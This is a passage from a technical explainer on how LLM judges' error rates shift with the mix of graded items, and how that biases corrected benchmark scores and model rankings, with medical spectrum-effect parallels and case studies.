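The invented judge passes 95% of the good items that are easy and 60% of the good items that are hard. Its sensitivity on any set of items therefore depends on how many of the true passes in the set are easy. In general, suppose a share wₖ of the true passes and a share vₖ of the true failures belong to kind k. Then

Se = Σ wₖSeₖ and Sp = Σ vₖSpₖ

where Seₖ and Spₖ are the judge's rates on that kind alone. A "kind" can be anything that affects how often the judge errs, such as length, topic or how subtle the mistakes are. With half of each class easy, as in the evaluation set, these averages give the earlier figures: Se = ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.775 and Sp = ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.825.

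If all the anchors are easy, the evaluator will instead measure an Se and Sp of about 0.95, and a J of about 0.90 rather than 0.60. Labelling more easy items narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the estimate. With 100 easy passes, the standard error of Se is about 2 points, and the value for the evaluation set is eight standard errors below the estimate. With 1,000, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

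Adding easy anchors also narrows the interval around the corrected score without removing its bias. Suppose the true rate is 90% and the judge grades 2,000 items. With 200 easy anchors, half from each class, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives about 74% ± 4.3 points. With 2,000, it gives 74% ± 2.5 points. The usual formula for the interval covers only sampling error, so it leaves out the bias of about 16 points.

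The weights for sensitivity and specificity can differ, and the overall share of easy items doesn't determine either set. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, and a model succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Easy tasks then make up 80% of its passes and 20% of its failures, so the judge's sensitivity on this model is 0.88 and its specificity is 0.75. Another model might succeed on half the tasks of each kind, which would make the judge's sensitivity 0.775 and its specificity 0.825. Both models have a true pass rate of 50% on the same tasks, but the judge passes 56.5% of the first model's outputs and 47.5% of the second's.

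Ameur and colleagues use the same averages for agents, replacing the two kinds with the features of a transcript (its length, the type of task, the number of tool calls). They assume that the judge is "blind", meaning that it is equally likely to pass two transcripts with the same features and the same true label, whichever agent produced them. The judge's error rates can then differ between agents only if their transcripts have a different mix of features.

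### Changing the share of passes and changing the item mix

An anchor set can have a different share of passes from the evaluation set but the same mix of items within the passes and within the failures. Statisticians call this *label shift*. It does not change Se or Sp, because each is a share within one class. The anchor set can also have a different mix of items within the passes or within the failures. This changes the weights in the averages, which changes Se or Sp unless the judge is equally accurate on every kind of item in that class.

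The next table applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to an evaluation set with a true rate of 50% and a judged rate of 47.5%. Each row uses error rates from a different anchor set, and each anchor set is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

| Anchor set | Se | Sp | J | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half easy in each class, 50% passes | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.60 | 50.0% |
| Half easy in each class, 90% passes | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.60 | 50.0% |
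| All easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 47.2% |
| All hard | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 58.3% |
| Easy passes, hard failures | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 26.9% |
| Hard passes, easy failures | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 77.3% |

The last two anchor sets have nearly the right J but give the worst scores. An evaluator could easily build one of them by accident, for example by taking passes from textbook answers and subtle failures from user complaints.

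Lee and colleagues count it as an advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction over prediction-powered inference that it survives such differences. Under label shift they are right. If φ is the share of passes among the anchors and λ is the weight on the judge, the PPI++ formula has a bias of

(φ − θ)(1 − λJ)

If 75% of the anchors are passes and the true pass rate is 50%, the estimate from human labels alone (λ = 0) is 25 points too high. The PPI++ estimate with the earlier weight of 0.56 is about 17 points too high, and the ordinary PPI estimate is 10 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses λ = 1/J, which removes the bias.

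Their proof requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets, which they justify by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt on both. But that only fixes how the judge treats a particular item. The chance of passing a good item is an average over many items, and it can change with the mix even if the judge would give every individual item the same verdict as before. So the assumption is safe in two situations:

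- The verdict depends on the true label alone, so the judge is equally accurate on every kind of item within a class.
- The judge's accuracy varies between kinds, but the item mix within each class is the same in the anchors as in the evaluation set.

Their simulation doesn't test the assumption, because it holds the judge's two error rates fixed. It keeps the true rate of the evaluation set at 50% and varies only the share of passes among the anchors, from 25% to 75%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their discussion of future work. They note that length or style may also affect verdicts, and suggest estimating separate confusion matrices for short and long responses. "Robust to distribution shift" is therefore too broad a description of the result, which shows robustness only to label shift.

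### The bias from borrowed error rates

The size of the error follows from the equations already given. Let a star mark the judge's rates on the evaluation set and a zero mark its rates on the anchors. The judged rate depends on the starred rates:

p = θSe⋆ + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp⋆)

The evaluator, who doesn't know these, puts the anchor rates into the correction and gets (p + Sp₀ − 1) / J₀. Substituting for p and subtracting θ leaves

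bias = [θ(Se⋆ − Se₀) + (1 − θ)(Sp₀ − Sp⋆)] / J₀

Ameur and colleagues prove that the corrected score converges to the true rate plus this bias as the samples grow. For easy anchors, the numerator is −0.175θ + 0.125(1 − θ), and J₀ is 0.90. The table gives the errors in percentage points for this correction, the uncorrected judged rate, and a correction based on hard anchors.

| True rate | Judged rate, uncorrected | Corrected with easy anchors | Corrected with hard anchors |
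|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +13.5 | +10.6 | −31.7 |
| 50% | −2.5 | −2.8 | +8.3 |
| 90% | −18.5 | −16.1 | +48.3 |

Easy anchors make the judge look nearly perfect, so the correction barely changes the raw score, but the evaluator now believes that score is free of bias. Hard anchors make the judge look worse than it is, and dividing by a J₀ of only 0.30 magnifies the mistake, so the corrected scores run from −22% to 138%. The evaluator can tell that something is wrong when scores fall below 0% or above 100%, whereas the scores from easy anchors all look reasonable.

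In both cases the bias is zero at a true rate of about 42%, where the errors in the two classes cancel. An evaluator who tested the correction on one fully labelled model with a true rate near 42% would find close agreement and might then wrongly trust it for a model with a true rate of 90%.

Switching to prediction-powered inference doesn't remove the problem. If the anchors have the right share of passes but the wrong item mix, the bias of PPI++ is the numerator above multiplied by λ. For ordinary PPI with easy anchors, the bias is +9.5, −2.5 and −14.5 points at the three true rates.

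Ameur and colleagues also express the change in sensitivity, Se⋆ − Se₀, as a covariance across the anchor passes. One variable is the judge's sensitivity on each kind of item. The other is that kind's share of the true passes in the evaluation set divided by its share of the anchor passes. If 80% of the anchor passes are easy, this ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for easy items and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for hard ones. The covariance is then −0.105, which equals the sensitivity of 0.775 in the evaluation set minus the 0.88 measured on the anchors.

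A covariance is zero if either quantity is constant, so an evaluator can safely reuse the error rates of a mediocre judge that errs equally often on every kind of item. Reuse may not be safe for a judge with a much lower average error rate if that rate varies between kinds of item. The formula also requires every kind of item in the evaluation set to appear among the anchors. If all the anchors are easy, the ratio for hard items has zero in its denominator, and reweighting the anchors cannot show how often the judge errs on hard items.

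When the anchors don't cover some kinds of item, an evaluator can only give a range for the true pass rate without further assumptions. The items of kinds that the anchors cover get a corrected score, and the rest could be anything from all failures to all passes. Ameur and colleagues give an example in which 20% of an agent's transcripts are of kinds with no usable anchors, and the range is 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Assuming that the judge was as accurate on the other transcripts as on short ones would have given 43.1%, which is outside the range.

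Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote does not solve the problem in general either. Three independent verdicts per item would raise the invented judge's accuracy on easy items from 0.95 to 0.99, but its sensitivity on hard items only from 0.60 to 0.65. With easy anchors and a true rate of 90%, the corrected score would still be 14.7 points too low, compared with 16.1 for a single verdict. If the judge were right less than half the time on some kind of item, voting would make it even less accurate there, and the bias could grow.

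The bias is zero whenever the numerator is zero, so the anchor rates can each be wrong as long as their errors cancel. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use this weaker condition in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They fit a function from judge scores to expected quality labels on one model's outputs, then label a small sample from each other model to test whether the function's average error there is zero. In their experiment, where GPT-5 supplied the labels, the function passed for three other configurations and failed for one that was deliberately unhelpful. A pass shows only that the errors currently average out for that model, so each new model needs its own test.

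### When two models change places

Evaluators often measure a judge once and apply the same two error rates to every model on a leaderboard. If all the models have the same item mix within each class, the starred rates are the same for every model, and the difference between two corrected scores is J⋆/J₀ times the true difference. Wrong error rates then distort the scores but not their order. With easy anchors, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6.7.

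The order can reverse only if the models differ in their item mix. For a better model a and a worse model b, with biases Bₐ and B_b, the condition for a reversal mentioned earlier is

B_b − Bₐ > θₐ − θ_b

Suppose model A has a true pass rate of 70% and model B has 60%. A tends to give long, unusual answers, so 70% of its passes are hard to grade, compared with 30% of B's. The judge's sensitivity is then 0.705 on A and 0.845 on B, and its specificity is 0.825 on both. An evaluator corrects both scores with Se = 0.775 and Sp = 0.825, reasonable averages for the two models together. The corrected scores are 61.8% for A, which is 8.2 points too low, and 67.0% for B, which is 7.0 points too high. These errors shift the gap between the models by 15.2 points, more than the true gap of 10, so B ranks above A.

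The uncorrected judged rates, 54.6% and 57.7%, were also in the wrong order. The correction widened the false lead from 3.1 points to 5.2 because it divided the difference by J₀. More judged items and more anchors would narrow the interval around that false lead until the lead appeared statistically significant.

Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, using the exact error rates of the anchor set so that sampling error in the anchors played no part. The largest bias was 24.5 points, the 95% intervals contained the agents' true success rates only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. Estimates that instead used human labels on a random sample of each agent's own transcripts had a maximum bias below 0.3 points.

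Fiedler simulated two models with a true difference of 5 points. The judge's J was 0.3 on one model and varied on the other. When the two values of J differed by 0.3, correcting both models with the same error rates gave more bias and less reliable intervals than not correcting. PPI++ with separate anchors for each model stayed comparatively stable. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J on each model and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with its interval. If the interval is far from zero, the models can't share error rates.

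Fiedler cautions that an interval for ΔJ containing zero is necessary for sharing but not sufficient. Suppose the judge has Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7 on the anchors but Se = 0.7 and Sp = 0.9 on a new model. J is 0.6 for both, so ΔJ is zero, yet by the bias formula the corrected score is 33 points too low at every true rate. Comparing Se and Sp separately is safer.

### Spectrum effects in medicine

Studies of medical tests have the same problem. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test's performance if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. A study that compares seriously ill patients with healthy volunteers is the medical equivalent of an anchor set of easy items.

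The standard example is carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that researchers hoped would reveal cancer of the colon or rectum. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that an early study found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with known advanced cancer, and much lower levels in healthy people and in people with various other conditions. Later studies included patients with less advanced cancer, and patients with other cancers or digestive disorders that doctors might mistake for it. The test was much less accurate in these studies, and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening. They kept it only as one part of the follow-up of patients already known to have the disease.

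The later patients changed the mix in both classes. The positives now included early cancers, which are hard to detect, and the negatives included other digestive disorders, which are hard to tell apart from cancer. The early result of 35 out of 36 was already fairly precise, with a Wilson interval from 0.86 to 0.995. It was a good estimate of sensitivity to advanced cancer, but a screening test has to find early cancer.

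The Catalog of Bias entry *Spectrum bias* cites a review that compared the accuracy of tests across studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls gave a ratio 4.9 times as high as other studies did. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so it is plausible that such studies exaggerate accuracy, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The invented judge's odds ratio is 22 times as high on easy anchors as on the evaluation set, well above the review's estimate but inside its interval.

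Researchers first called the problem *spectrum bias*. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect" instead. Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer that name because variation between groups of patients is an inherent property of a test. A better study could remove a bias and find the test's one true sensitivity, but if the test performs differently in different groups, there is no single value to find. Mulherin and Miller recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each group, as far as the sample size allows. The paper *Spectrum bias*, which takes a general practitioner's perspective, points out that studies tend to report weighted averages over broad populations, but a doctor usually needs the figure for the patient's own group.

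Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an invented test for bacterial infection. One report compares patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. Another studies the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. Both reports could be correct about the people they studied. But if 10% of a family doctor's patients with a cough or sore throat have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first report and 50% according to the second.

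### Why the true rate and the error rates often move together

A diagnostic test's sensitivity often varies with the prevalence of the disease, although in theory it should not, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and the test's sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence.

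Sensitivity and specificity can change with how common a disease is, because many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. For example, a doctor diagnoses diabetes when a patient's fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. Any measurement has some error, but the error changes the diagnosis only for people whose true value is close to the cut-off. Accuracy therefore depends on how many people are close to it. In a population where diabetes is rare, most people who have it are only just above 7.0, so the test misses many of them. Most people without it are far below, so there are few false alarms. As the whole population moves up the scale, the disease becomes more common, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, these shifts changed sensitivity and specificity by as much as 30 percentage points.

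The share of people with the disease doesn't cause these changes by itself. In two simulated populations, 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when values were spread around a single peak, but 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two separate groups with few people near the cut-off.

The quality of a model's outputs can also lie on a scale, with human graders passing everything above some standard. The passes of a weak model are then mostly marginal, and the failures of a strong model are mostly near misses. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, humans pass everything above 0, and the judge applies the same standard but misperceives quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Three models with average qualities of −1, 0 and 1 then give:

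| Model | True rate | Se | Sp | J | Judged rate | Corrected with the middle model's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 16% | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 19% | 5% |
| Middle | 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Strong | 84% | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 81% | 95% |

The judge gives an item of a given quality the same chance of passing whichever of the three models produced it, but error rates measured on the middle model are still wrong for the other two. Correcting with those error rates makes the estimate about 11 points too low for the weak model and about 11 points too high for the strong one, while the uncorrected judged rates are within 3 points of the truth. J is nearly the same for all three models, so ΔJ does not reveal the problem.

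Label shift on its own is therefore less common than a reader of the proof by Lee and colleagues might think. An evaluator can produce it deliberately by randomly dropping some of the failures from a labelled set. But when the true rate differs because one model is better or one set of tasks is harder, the mix of items within each class will usually differ too. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that sensitivity and specificity are independent of how common a disease is only under conditions that tests rarely meet, such as the disease being truly either present or absent.

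Error rates can depend on which items are labelled even when the condition is yes-or-no. A woman is either pregnant or not, but a pregnancy test will appear more sensitive at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy. Similarly, the final answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, but a judge may miss some kinds of wrong answer much more often than others.

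## How far LLM judges' error rates move between kinds of item

The invented judge is 35 points less sensitive on hard items than on easy ones. Some real judges vary by more than that between long and short items, between subjects, or between the models they grade. But researchers have seldom measured this against human labels, and several cases below use an answer key or software tests instead.

### Long and short agent runs

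AgentRewardBench, published in 2025, contains recorded runs of web agents, which are language models that operate a browser to carry out tasks such as finding a phone for sale and posting an offer. Experts marked each run as a success or a failure, and the benchmark includes the verdicts of several LLM judges on the same runs. Ameur and colleagues give these sensitivities for three of the judges:

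| Judge | Se, shortest third of runs | Se, longest third of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

They take the figures from an earlier analysis that they neither cite nor rerun. The last column may also rest on as few as 44 successful runs, the smallest number that could produce all three figures. The judges would then have passed 8, 16 and 21 of them. Even with so few runs, the Wilson interval for AER would be 0.10 to 0.32, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.84.

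The same analysis corrected each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents' runs. The corrected scores ranged from 18.6 points too low to 9.7 points too high.

Length may not be the cause. Long runs may involve harder tasks, some agents may produce more long runs, and the longest group includes runs that reached a cap on their length. Ameur and colleagues make no causal claim. They have planned an experiment that would change only how a run is presented to the judge, but have not carried it out.

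An evaluator can use length as a warning sign without knowing why it matters, but the right fix depends on the reason. For example, if the judge errs mainly on capped runs, weighting the anchors by length will work only if, at each length, capped runs make up the same share of the anchors as of the evaluation set.

### Stronger and weaker agents

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, examined how judges' errors on AgentRewardBench vary with the agent being judged. The data cover 1,106 runs by four agents on 300 tasks, with verdicts from 15 automatic evaluators, nearly all of them LLM judges. One judge based on GPT-4o passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of the failed runs, depending on the agent, so its specificity ranged from about 0.95 to 0.82.

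Some of that range could arise because the agents failed at different tasks, so Li also compared failed runs on the same task. All 15 evaluators passed the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, more often than the other agents' failures, by an average of 5.0 points. All 15 passed the failures of Llama 3.3 70B, the least successful agent, less often, by an average of 6.7 points. But when Li tested each evaluator separately and adjusted for the number of tests, only 5 showed a statistically clear dependence on the agent.

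The differences were much larger for coding agents. Li had three judges grade patches from 35 submissions for 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The submissions all used the same simple program, mini-SWE-agent, mostly with different language models. Each judge saw the issue and the proposed patch. The projects' own tests, not people, determined whether a patch had worked.

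| Judge | Failed patches the judge passed: lowest agent | Median agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.5% | 65.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% | 66.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% | 40.0% | 69.0% |

The judges were again more likely to pass failed patches from better agents. Comparing patches for the same issue, Li found an average rank correlation of 0.82 between an agent's success rate and the judges' tendency to pass its failed patches. The correlation was still 0.78 without empty patches, which any judge can reject and weak agents might submit more often. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different program, OpenHands, found the same pattern on the same issues.

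Sensitivity rose with the coding agents' ability while specificity fell, as in the earlier example with quality on a continuous scale. J barely changed in that example, but among the coding agents specificity fell faster than sensitivity rose, so J was lower for better agents.

The extreme figures are approximate because the best agent produced only about 56 failed patches, and because software tests sometimes reject a valid fix, in which case the judge was right to pass it. Li says an independent human review of the patches is still to come.

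Task difficulty had opposite effects in the two datasets. On the web tasks, the LLM judges passed 12% of failures when no other agent had solved the task, and 23% to 26% when at least one had. Contrary to what Li expected, the coding judges passed far fewer failures on issues that many other agents had solved. An evaluator therefore needs labels from the tasks in question to know whether a judge is more or less accurate on easy tasks.

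Li also tested whether error rates measured for a judge on one version of an agent can be reused for the next. Across 20 pairs of successive versions and three judges, the uncorrected difference between versions was wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

The uncorrected figure was fairly accurate because two errors partly cancelled. A low J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) shrinks the difference between versions, while the judge's greater leniency towards the newer, usually better version inflates it. The correction removes the first error but divides the second by J. The median error rates imply a J of about 0.2 to 0.4, so the second error becomes about 2.5 to 5 times as large.

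Re-running the judge on old anchors would not have detected this. Li points out that those outputs never change, so the check can reveal a change in the judge but not in the items it grades.

### Two models and four subjects

Fiedler measured both kinds of error for two judges (Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B) grading two models (Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on four subjects from MMLU-Pro. Each judge read a question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The test's answer key supplied the true label. A random third of the questions served as anchors, 239 to 430 per subject.

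Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity:

| Subject | Mistral Large on Gemma 3 | Mistral Large on Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 4 on Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 on Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.887, 0.509 | 0.947, 0.569 | 0.878, 0.764 | 0.919, 0.752 |
| Biology | 0.746, 0.348 | 0.988, 0.395 | 0.746, 0.435 | 0.975, 0.553 |
| Law | 0.862, 0.279 | 0.842, 0.342 | 0.768, 0.624 | 0.850, 0.637 |
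| Engineering | 0.705, 0.637 | 0.650, 0.796 | 0.475, 0.891 | 0.512, 0.915 |

The judge's error rates varied more with the subject than with the graded model. Gemma 4, as the judge, had a sensitivity of 0.975 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers but 0.512 on its engineering answers. With an anchor set of biology questions, Gemma 4 would appear to accept nearly all correct answers, even though it rejects almost half of the correct engineering answers.

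The largest difference between graded models is in biology, where both judges passed nearly all of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only three quarters of Gemma 3's. The two judges had exactly the same sensitivity on Gemma 3, which suggests that something in its answers caused the rejections. A model can choose the right letter after incomplete or faulty reasoning. If a judge then rejects the reasoning, as instructed, the rejection counts as a judge error when scored against the answer key.

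Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using error rates measured only on Qwen 2.5, as a team might if it had labels for its current model but not for a new one. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected biology scores were 24% for Gemma 3, whose true accuracy was 77%, and 58% for Qwen 2.5, whose true accuracy was 72%. The correction turned Gemma 3's true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

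The bias formula predicts 46 of the 52 points missing from Gemma 3's score, and sampling error accounts for the other 6. Sampling error also accounts for Qwen 2.5's low score, because that score was corrected using Qwen 2.5's own error rates.

The difference in J was a clear warning sign in this case. J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13. The warning was much weaker in mathematics, where both judges had a moderate J on both models and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points there, but the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both corrected gaps excluded zero.

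The table below shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points, under each method. The last two columns show whether the anchors gave a warning, meaning that a 95% interval for the difference between models excluded zero.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared correction | PPI++ | Warning from J | Warning from Se or Sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 | no | yes |
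| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | no | no |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 | yes | yes |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 | yes | yes |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 | no | no |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 | no | no |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 | no | yes |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 | no | no |

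The shared correction's interval missed the true lead in six of the eight rows, all except law with Mistral Large and engineering with Gemma 4. The difference in J gave a warning in two of those six, and comparing sensitivity and specificity separately gave a warning in four. In engineering, for instance, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3 but its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher, so the two differences partly cancelled out in J.

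Neither check detected the mathematics error with Gemma 4 as the judge, whose sensitivity was 4 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen 2.5. The interval for that difference (−8.7 to +0.5 points) just included zero, but a 4-point difference is enough to produce a bias of about 5 points after dividing by J. To keep the bias below 1 point, the two sensitivities would have to be within about 1 point of each other, and showing that would take roughly 25 times as many labels. An evaluator with that many labels would not need to share error rates between models.

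PPI++ did much better with the same total number of labels, divided between the two models. Its interval contained the true lead in seven of the eight rows. The exception was biology with Mistral Large, where the estimate of +14.9 points had the right sign but the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, missed the true lead. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, and Gemma 3's lead was apparently larger on those than on the rest. Doubling the labels narrowed the intervals but left the biology estimates at about +14, so both biology intervals then missed the true lead.

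Both judges graded the same answers, so the eight rows are not independent tests. They still show that a shared correction can fail when error rates differ by too little for a few hundred labels to detect.

### Outputs that a filter selected

Safety judges often do well in their developers' tests, which tend to contain many clear refusals and violations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges on harder material. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and used five methods to try to make four open-weight models comply. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counted as harmful.

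To measure accuracy, the researchers balanced the data so that half the outputs for each combination of model and method were harmful, which means guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was in the fifties (the paper gives both 53% and 57%) and varied with the model that produced the outputs. On plain requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Because the data were balanced, these accuracies correspond to J values of −0.10 and 0.16.

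These numbers measure the judges' accuracy only on outputs that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. To save labelling effort, the researchers had people label only those outputs. Every harmless output in the study was therefore one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The study left out the easy refusals and any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had missed.

This filtering can greatly change the result. Suppose StrongREJECT correctly clears 95% of harmless outputs, and another judge clears 99% of those but only 30% of the rest. That judge clears 30% of the harmless outputs in the filtered sample, but about 96% of all harmless outputs. The 30% figure is the right one for a team that reads only flagged outputs, while the 96% figure is the right one for correcting a violation rate over all outputs.

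The study shows that safety judges' good results on ordinary validation data reveal little about their accuracy on flagged outputs. It doesn't show that the judges are close to guessing in general. The differences between models are also informative, since all the outputs went through the same filter.

*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) also used a filter, but had no human labels for most of the items the filter selected. The study had four language models translate 1,700 passages from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It measured each translation's distance from three published human versions, using a numerical representation of meaning. Three LLM judges then graded the 1,203 most distant translations as valid, slightly wrong or seriously wrong.

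To check the judges, one of the authors graded 300 translations, of which 200 were below the cut-off for the main set. The judges' majority verdict matched the author's label on 80% of them. On the main set, only agreement among the judges is available:

| Pair of judges | Same verdict, 300 checked translations | Same verdict, 1,203 distant translations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Kimi | 81.3% | 75.6% |
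| DeepSeek and Qwen | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| Kimi and Qwen | 86.3% | 81.5% |

Agreement fell for every pair of judges, which Metzger and colleagues attribute to more difficult or ambiguous cases. That is plausible, but lower agreement does not prove lower accuracy. When two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. DeepSeek and Qwen disagreed on 25% of the distant translations. Their error rates on the checked translations were 22% and 17%, which add up to 39%, so they could disagree on 25% without making errors more often.

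The check also provides little information about serious errors. The author found only 15 in the 300 translations, and the majority verdict identified 10 of them. The Wilson interval for that share runs from 0.42 to 0.85, even before allowing for any change between the two sets.

### Different benchmarks

Teams often choose a judge by its results on a public benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* tests 21 judges on three sets of paired answers and shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. On MT-Bench, the judge has to match experts' preferences between chatbot answers. On JudgeBench, it has to pick the objectively correct answer. RewardBench contains pairs in which one answer is already marked as better.

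More than half of the judges moved at least four places in the rankings by kappa between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th to 20th, although the abstract gives the largest change as 14.

Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. On MT-Bench, all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and neighbouring judges are typically less than one point apart, so a different sample of questions could easily reorder them. Raw agreement with the labels gives stronger evidence:

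| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.664 | 0.892 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.956 | 0.943 |

The two judges are nearly equal on MT-Bench but 29 points apart on JudgeBench. A team that needs to know whether answers are correct would make a bad mistake by choosing the cheaper judge based on MT-Bench.

These figures measure agreement on pairs, so they can't be converted into sensitivity and specificity for pass-or-fail grading. The three benchmarks also differ in both their items and their tasks. A judge may be good at predicting which answer people prefer but poor at checking a proof.

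Some judges did well throughout. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, second and first by kappa, and Claude Opus 4.6 never ranked below fourth. If a judge makes few errors on every kind of item, its overall error rates can't change as much, which is a good reason to prefer such a judge even if it costs more.

### Cases where the rates held

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for their work, checked its judge on a second sample because the first, labelled by five people, had been available to the developers while they built the judge. For the second sample, an expert labelled 100 runs from the developers' own evaluation without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 50 of these runs as violations and cleared the other 50. All 100 had already failed an automatic check.

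The judge had flagged all 36 violations that the expert found. With the sample weighted to represent all the failing runs, the judge had correctly cleared 90.5% of the runs without a violation. The developers concluded that the judge's performance had not declined, and they adjusted their results using these new rates instead of the old ones.

The perfect detection rate is uncertain. The published figures imply that the judge cleared about 73% of the failing runs. A sample of 50 of these cleared runs contained no violations, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 7% among all of the cleared runs. At 7%, the judge would have caught only about 79% of all violations. The result is still encouraging because it comes from the same kind of long runs that the judge had to grade.

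Ravikumar's audit of recommendations found a similar net bias (false passes minus false fails) for all the graded models, so comparing their uncorrected scores largely cancels the bias. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity can still differ between models with the same net bias, and the audit had few labels for each model.

The studies with the largest changes also contain evidence of stability. Of the 16 differences in sensitivity or specificity between Fiedler's two graded models, 12 had intervals that included zero. In Li's web-agent data, the judges treated GPT-4o's runs much like the other agents' runs on the same tasks. The ranking of the 35 coding agents by judged score was close to their ranking by test results, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. The agents' true success rates ranged from 20% to 78%, and with differences that large, the rankings can stay similar even when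 the judge's error rates vary greatly between agents.

Judges are less reliable when the versions they compare have similar success rates. In half of Li's 20 pairs of successive versions, the true difference was below 5 points. No judge confidently rated a real improvement as a decline, but in 8 of 60 cases a judge reported an improvement that the test results could not establish. One upgrade changed the true success rate by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4, but two of the judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

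### Changes that researchers have yet to isolate

None of these studies changed one property of an item while keeping everything else the same. Long runs may also be hard runs, and a new model brings both a new writing style and new kinds of mistake. An evaluator can therefore use the results as a sign that a judge's rates may differ, but not to predict its sensitivity on, say, runs twice as long as the anchors.

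Evidence on how error rates differ between languages is also incomplete. *BabelJudge* (2026) compares judges across languages, but it creates wrong answers by damaging good ones. This makes labels easy to produce and gives every language the same types of error. But a judge that detects a deleted sentence or a corrupted number may still miss a fluent mistake in a model's own output, so its error rates on damaged text can't replace rates measured on real outputs.

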